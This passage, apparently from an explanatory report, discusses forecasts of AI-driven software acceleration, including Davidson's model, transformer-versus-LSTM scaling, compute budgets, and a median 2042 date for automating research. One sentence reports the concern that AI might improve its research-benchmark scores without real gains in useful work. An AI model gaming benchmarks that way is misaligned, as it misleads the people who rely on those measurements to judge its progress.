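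Davidson's reviewer found a clearer dependence on scale in language models. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind current language models, over an older design, the LSTM, grows with compute. If this trend held from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP, the transformer's efficiency advantage would grow another 150-fold. If later discoveries follow the same pattern, they would help developers with large budgets more, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips would miss much of the gain.

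The importance of world output differs greatly between these results. If Davidson's acceleration improved software a hundredfold to a thousandfold within a year, even 30% economic growth would matter little, since it would make the budget only 1.35 times as large. The initial stock of chips would matter more, because it determines how many AI researchers and experiments can run at once, and that stock depends on the share of output investors had already spent. If experiments need ever more compute, the share of output spent on compute has to keep rising, and once it stops rising, economic growth becomes one of the few remaining sources of progress.

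Even on Davidson's view, budgets remain important for most of the time before full automation. In the 10,000 runs, the median date when AI can automate all software and hardware research is late 2042, only a few months before it can automate everything else. If the acceleration required full automation of research, it would come too late to replace the spending that made it possible. It could start much earlier if AI research turns out to be far easier to automate than other work. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might become very good at improving its scores on research benchmarks without getting much better at economically valuable work. Software could then advance quickly while output, and the budgets that depend on it, hardly changed.

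AI companies could narrow the disagreement by publishing data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the labs, how research spending is split between people, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 compute bill covers part of the spending split, for one company and one year.
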